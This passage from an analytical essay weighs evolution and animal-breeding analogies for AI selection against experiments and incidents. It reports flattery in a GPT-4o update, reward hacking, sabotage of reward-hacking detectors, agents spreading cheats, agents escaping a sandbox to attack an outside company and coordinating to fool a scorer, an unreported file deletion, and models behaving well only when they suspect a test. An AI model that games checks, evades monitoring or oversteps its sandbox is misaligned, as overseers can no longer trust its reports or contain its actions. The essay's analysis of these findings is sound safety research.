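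Pope, speaking only for himself, replied that inferring facts about machine learning from evolution is "only slightly less absurd" than inferring facts about cheesy humour from dairy products. Soares had objected that an AI can know what people want without caring about it. Pope said this misread the joint essay, whose claim was about the order in which an AI learns things. He argued that human values are easy to learn and to connect to decisions, so an AI should acquire them before it becomes able to destroy civilization.

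This only partly answers the squirrel example. Even without the evolution analogy, a test can't show what a system would do with an option it has never had. That is a reason for uncertainty, but Soares needs a further reason to expect the worst. The human example was supposed to provide it, but Pope has shown that it is a less reliable guide than Soares assumes.

### Breeding as the closer comparison

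Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection because developers deliberately shape what they train. He thinks that if people had been breeding humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, those humans would quite likely have both traits across the range of behaviour we see today. The traits might break down only at abilities far beyond those of current humans, especially if the friendliest and cleverest people did the breeding.

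Boudry and Friederich go further and use breeding to describe the selection that acts on AIs now. Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated when people control which members reproduce. By this definition, AIs are more clearly domesticated than house cats, because people decide which AI systems to develop, copy and withdraw, while most cats choose their own mates. Hendrycks's conditions for natural selection hold for dogs too, yet breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Other breeders produced fighting dogs, so a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. An army, for example, could breed AIs to be lethal.

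Boudry and Friederich respond to the objection that a clever AI might understand what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. They answer that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what the selection argument was meant to show. Selection could produce this deception only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They admit that a deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in some other way, so their answer does more to weaken Hendrycks's explanation of the danger than to show that the danger is smaller.

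In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels drew a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They found it less reassuring. Boudry responded with *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and his Quillette essay mentioned earlier is a version of that response.

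The main objection Boudry addresses is that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which hardly affect whether people can control them, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than grandmasters without having become harder to control. That example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves. Farm animals don't answer the objection either, because humans have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves, as The NESS (2026), the site of a sceptics' society, points out.

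Boudry is more persuasive about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Müller and his co-authors think selection among these models looks more like ecology than husbandry, because so many people are doing it. Boudry points out that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of breeders with different tastes, many of whom had no plan. Such variety makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type. Some users could still breed AIs for manipulation or attack, but Boudry attributes that to human intentions rather than blind evolution.

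Boudry accepts that developers may increasingly choose AIs by their outward behaviour without understanding what is inside, and notes that dog breeders did the same for millennia. But selecting on appearances can favour whatever the breeder's test misses, much as incomplete antibiotic treatment favours resistant bacteria. Suppose that one in a million faulty models has a well-hidden fault, and that a test rejects 99% of ordinary faulty models but only half of those with well-hidden faults. If developers copy the survivors and test again, each round multiplies the ratio of well-hidden faults to ordinary ones by 50. After four rounds, models with well-hidden faults make up about 86% of the faulty models that remain.

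### Outside the breeder's conditions

Defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have used similar reasoning against the breeding comparison. A tiger's bright orange coat hides it from deer, which can't tell orange from green, but selection didn't constrain how visible the tiger was to people. Developers may likewise correct only the behaviour they know to look for. Breeders who wanted pugs with flat faces also got pugs that struggle to breathe, even though they started with an animal they knew well.

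The defenders add that developers can't stage the situation that matters most, in which an AI could really take power. A government might test a general it distrusts by handing over one battalion at a time, but a general who stays loyal with one battalion might still revolt when given the whole army. A staged opportunity to seize power would also have to fool an AI that may be cleverer than the people staging it.

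One critic in the same discussion accepts that superintelligence is dangerous but thinks the tiger argument makes training look more haphazard than it is. Networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit their data, and developers can supply billions of examples of what they want. Training routinely produces fluent language models, whereas no breeder could produce a dog that speaks fluent English. The critic worries instead that developers will choose the wrong data or rewards, particularly once AIs generate data faster than people can check it. This worry is more specific than the one in the tiger argument, and better training could reduce it.

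Feral dogs also offer some evidence about what happens when domesticated animals leave human control. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that they differ from wolves, which humans never domesticated. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. An AI that escaped human control might likewise keep much of the behavior it learned in training. But a feral dog is no cleverer than its domesticated ancestors, while Soares and Yudkowsky fear an AI that escapes because it has become cleverer than the people who trained it.

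## What experiments and deployed systems show

In September 2023 Pope wrote that every OpenAI assistant up to GPT-4 had been more robustly aligned than the one before, and saw no strong reason to expect the trend to reverse suddenly. He also expected simple methods such as RLHF to work even on AIs with superhuman abilities. Researchers have since tested many newer models, but most of their findings concern training, some concern human selection, and very few concern natural selection, which Hendrycks's argument depends on.

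### Has each model been better aligned than the last?

OpenAI's record after GPT-4 is uneven. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

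People then chose the flattering model. A small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the users had responded well. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Within two days of the full release, the company could see a problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version.

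Training and human selection both wrongly favoured flattery in this case, much as Marks had warned that raters reward what looks good to them. Natural selection played no visible part, since the update came from a deliberate change to the reward and OpenAI withdrew it before competitors could respond. The speed of the correction supports Pope and Belrose's view that developers can fix what they notice. But this flattery was blatant, and a model that agreed with its users only slightly too often might have passed the same trial and stayed in use.

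The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models simulated cybersecurity tests and watched for attacks on targets outside the permitted scope. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's later model made such attacks more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block these attacks, so the result shows what training had inclined the model to do, not how often users would see an attack succeed.

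Pope's claim of steady improvement therefore no longer holds, but none of these setbacks is the lasting collapse of alignment that a sharp left turn would bring. His prediction about RLHF is harder to judge because no model yet surpasses people at everything and developers no longer rely on human ratings alone. They also reward models for passing automatic checks, such as tests of whether a program works, which allows reward hacking.

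### Training for sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested what happens when the reward comes from a market. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, with 1,024 of each for training and another 1,024 for testing.

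For each item, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different backgrounds, gave their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. In the simpler training method, El and Zou discarded the losing message and trained the model to make the winning one more likely. In the second, which they call text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the audience had thought. They then used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content, and checked GPT-4o's accuracy against human judgments.

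The table gives their results for text feedback. A model that wins 50% of its contests is no more persuasive than it was before training.

| Model and task | Contests won against its untrained version | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% misrepresented the product | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% misrepresented the product | 2.60% |
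| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% contained disinformation | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% contained disinformation | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% contained disinformation | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% contained disinformation | 5.53% |

The harm usually rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it changed a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80.

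The percentages in El and Zou's abstract sound more dramatic than the table because they are relative increases from low starting points. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, which is about 31 more posts in every thousand. The 14% rise in misleading sales pitches is about three more in every thousand. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms that came from different models or training methods.

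Dishonesty and success also did not always rise together. With the simpler training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but Qwen won almost no extra sales. Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its posts became more popular. Either result would be unlikely if audiences consistently rewarded lies.

In this training experiment, the simulated buyers decided which messages a model should learn from, not which model would be copied. The result supports the idea that even weak competition can do damage by determining what gradient descent trains a model to do. The experiment also leaves out much of what restrains a real seller. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't return a case that turned out not to be silicone or leave a bad review. El and Zou did test persuasiveness on real people, who preferred the trained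 Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But they didn't add a penalty for false claims to the training, which is the first thing Pope and Belrose would expect a responsible developer to do.

### What a model learns when it learns to cheat

El and Zou rewarded something at least close to a false sales pitch. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers found that reward hacking can also lead to misbehaviour that nobody rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that Anthropic knew a model could cheat on. One trick was to make a program exit early with a signal that all its tests had passed.

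The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to cooperate with imaginary criminals and to reason about deceiving its developers. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat conversations. The model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it used tools to carry out tasks as an agent. This counts against Pope's confidence in simple RLHF, because the training changed behaviour mainly in the kind of situation it covered. More varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting also worked better, and stopped the wider misbehaviour even though the model continued to cheat. Apparently the model no longer learned to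 associate cheating with being a bad actor.

Like *Moloch's Bargain*, this study is about training, since the researchers trained one model, not a population of rivals. It shows that Pope and Belrose are right about how much training can do, but not worried enough about what it does when a model can earn reward by cheating. The remedies also came from training, but someone had to know about the cheating before choosing them.

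### Copying and selection among agents

Developers now run AI agents in large teams, and an agent can pick up a habit from a teammate without any change to its weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated.

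Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent cheating, as 34% of the agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down. The habit also carried over to a different problem with an empty record. There, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. As a rough guide, if each cheating agent is seen by three agents that haven't seen cheating before, it produces about 1.3 new cheats (3 × 0.44), and the behaviour spreads. If only two see it, it produces about 0.9, and the behaviour dies out. Developers could therefore reduce the spread of cheating considerably by limiting what agents see of one another's work.

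In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Pope had argued in 2023 that a developer who doesn't want an AI inclined to escape shouldn't train it on data that teaches it to escape. But a strong enough drive to score well was all these agents needed to break out, even without a general wish for freedom.

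Neither case tests natural selection among AIs. Vaid's agents copied cheats, but that doesn't show that cheats get copied more than honest solutions. Cheating agents also didn't multiply and replace honest ones.

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes came closer to such a test in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents played a game in which one player could give up some resources so that another received twice that amount. After each generation the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Although this rule was the same for every model, groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up far more cooperative, and richer, than groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those running GPT-4o.

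So selection for wealth didn't reliably produce selfish agents, and the outcome depended heavily on which model developers had supplied. This gives Pope limited support, because every group contained copies of a single model, whereas Hendrycks expects different AIs to compete. Cooperation among AIs also doesn't resolve Hendrycks's worry that such cooperation would leave people out.

### Do buyers reject models that cheat?

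In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how AI models behave. To test for reward hacking, the company gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured how often they cheated. Cheating included tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

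OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 8.0% and 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, between 16.6% and 44.1% for four open-weight models, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

Gaps this wide suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal. All these companies face the same competition, so if competition determined how models behave, their scores should be closer together. Scores also vary within a single company, which supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, more than three times Opus 5.5's score. However, the margins of error are wide, so the order of models with similar scores means little. For Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

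What counts as cheating can also depend on wording. In a chess test, GPT-6 Astra had to show its ability to beat the best chess programs. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) found that the model used a chess program to choose its moves in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that called for the model's own reasoning, and the model didn't use the program in any of five further attempts. Five attempts are too few to rule out that it would still use the program perhaps as much as 45% of the time. But some apparent cheating is evidently a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, though the failure to disclose the program is harder to excuse.

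Clearer instructions don't always help as much. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs checked. A strict warning that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest warning, and four cheated more with a warning than without one. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test.

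The same experiment shows how human selection could favour models that cheat. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating made some models look up to five times as capable as they were. A buyer who compares only pass rates would prefer those models, even if the buyer didn't want a model that cheats. Developers who use pass rates to decide which version to release could make the same mistake.

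It is unknown whether buyers really do this. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash remained on sale despite their scores, so the market evidently doesn't remove such models quickly. But Gray Swan published its comparison only at the start of December, and customers may also value low prices or speed more than good conduct. On the other hand, the seven lowest scores all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest companies in the industry, which would be surprising if the market strongly rewarded cheating. Measuring selection would require comparing the models' cheating rates with their later sales, while controlling for price and ability. That would supply the covariance term of the Price equation, and neither side has a figure for it.

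### Tests that a model can recognise

Anthropic tested two versions of its most powerful model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to see whether they would use passwords or files from outside it. By the company's own figures, Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. Competition alone didn't produce such a large drop in a few months. The most likely cause is training, and on its face the result is among the best evidence for Pope and Belrose's position.

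But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in separate tests, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and otherwise breaks the rules as often as Mythos 5 did. If it suspects a share $a$ of the tests, its measured rate is

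$$39\% \times (1 - a)$$

This comes to 3.1% when $a$ is about 92%. A model that had learned only to recognise tests could therefore produce the same improvement as one that had learned to respect the sandbox, so the 3.1% figure is consistent with both explanations. Nothing shows that Mythos 5.2 learned only to recognise tests. It may suspect a test and behave well for unrelated reasons, and Mythos 5 may have suspected some tests too.

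This weakens the advantage that Pope and Belrose saw in resetting an AI's memory after each test. A reset keeps a model from learning about the testers during the tests, but doesn't help if the model could already recognise them before testing began. In 2023 Pope could point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which misbehaved so openly that models of its generation clearly weren't hiding their faults. But a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may still be hiding faults.

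Developers can also use the access to a model's internals that Pope and Belrose emphasise. They can look for the internal activity that accompanies the model's suspicion that it is being tested, suppress it and run the same scenarios again. If the rate of misbehaviour stays near 3%, the improvement is probably real. If it climbs back towards 39%, training has mostly taught the model to behave well when it suspects a test.
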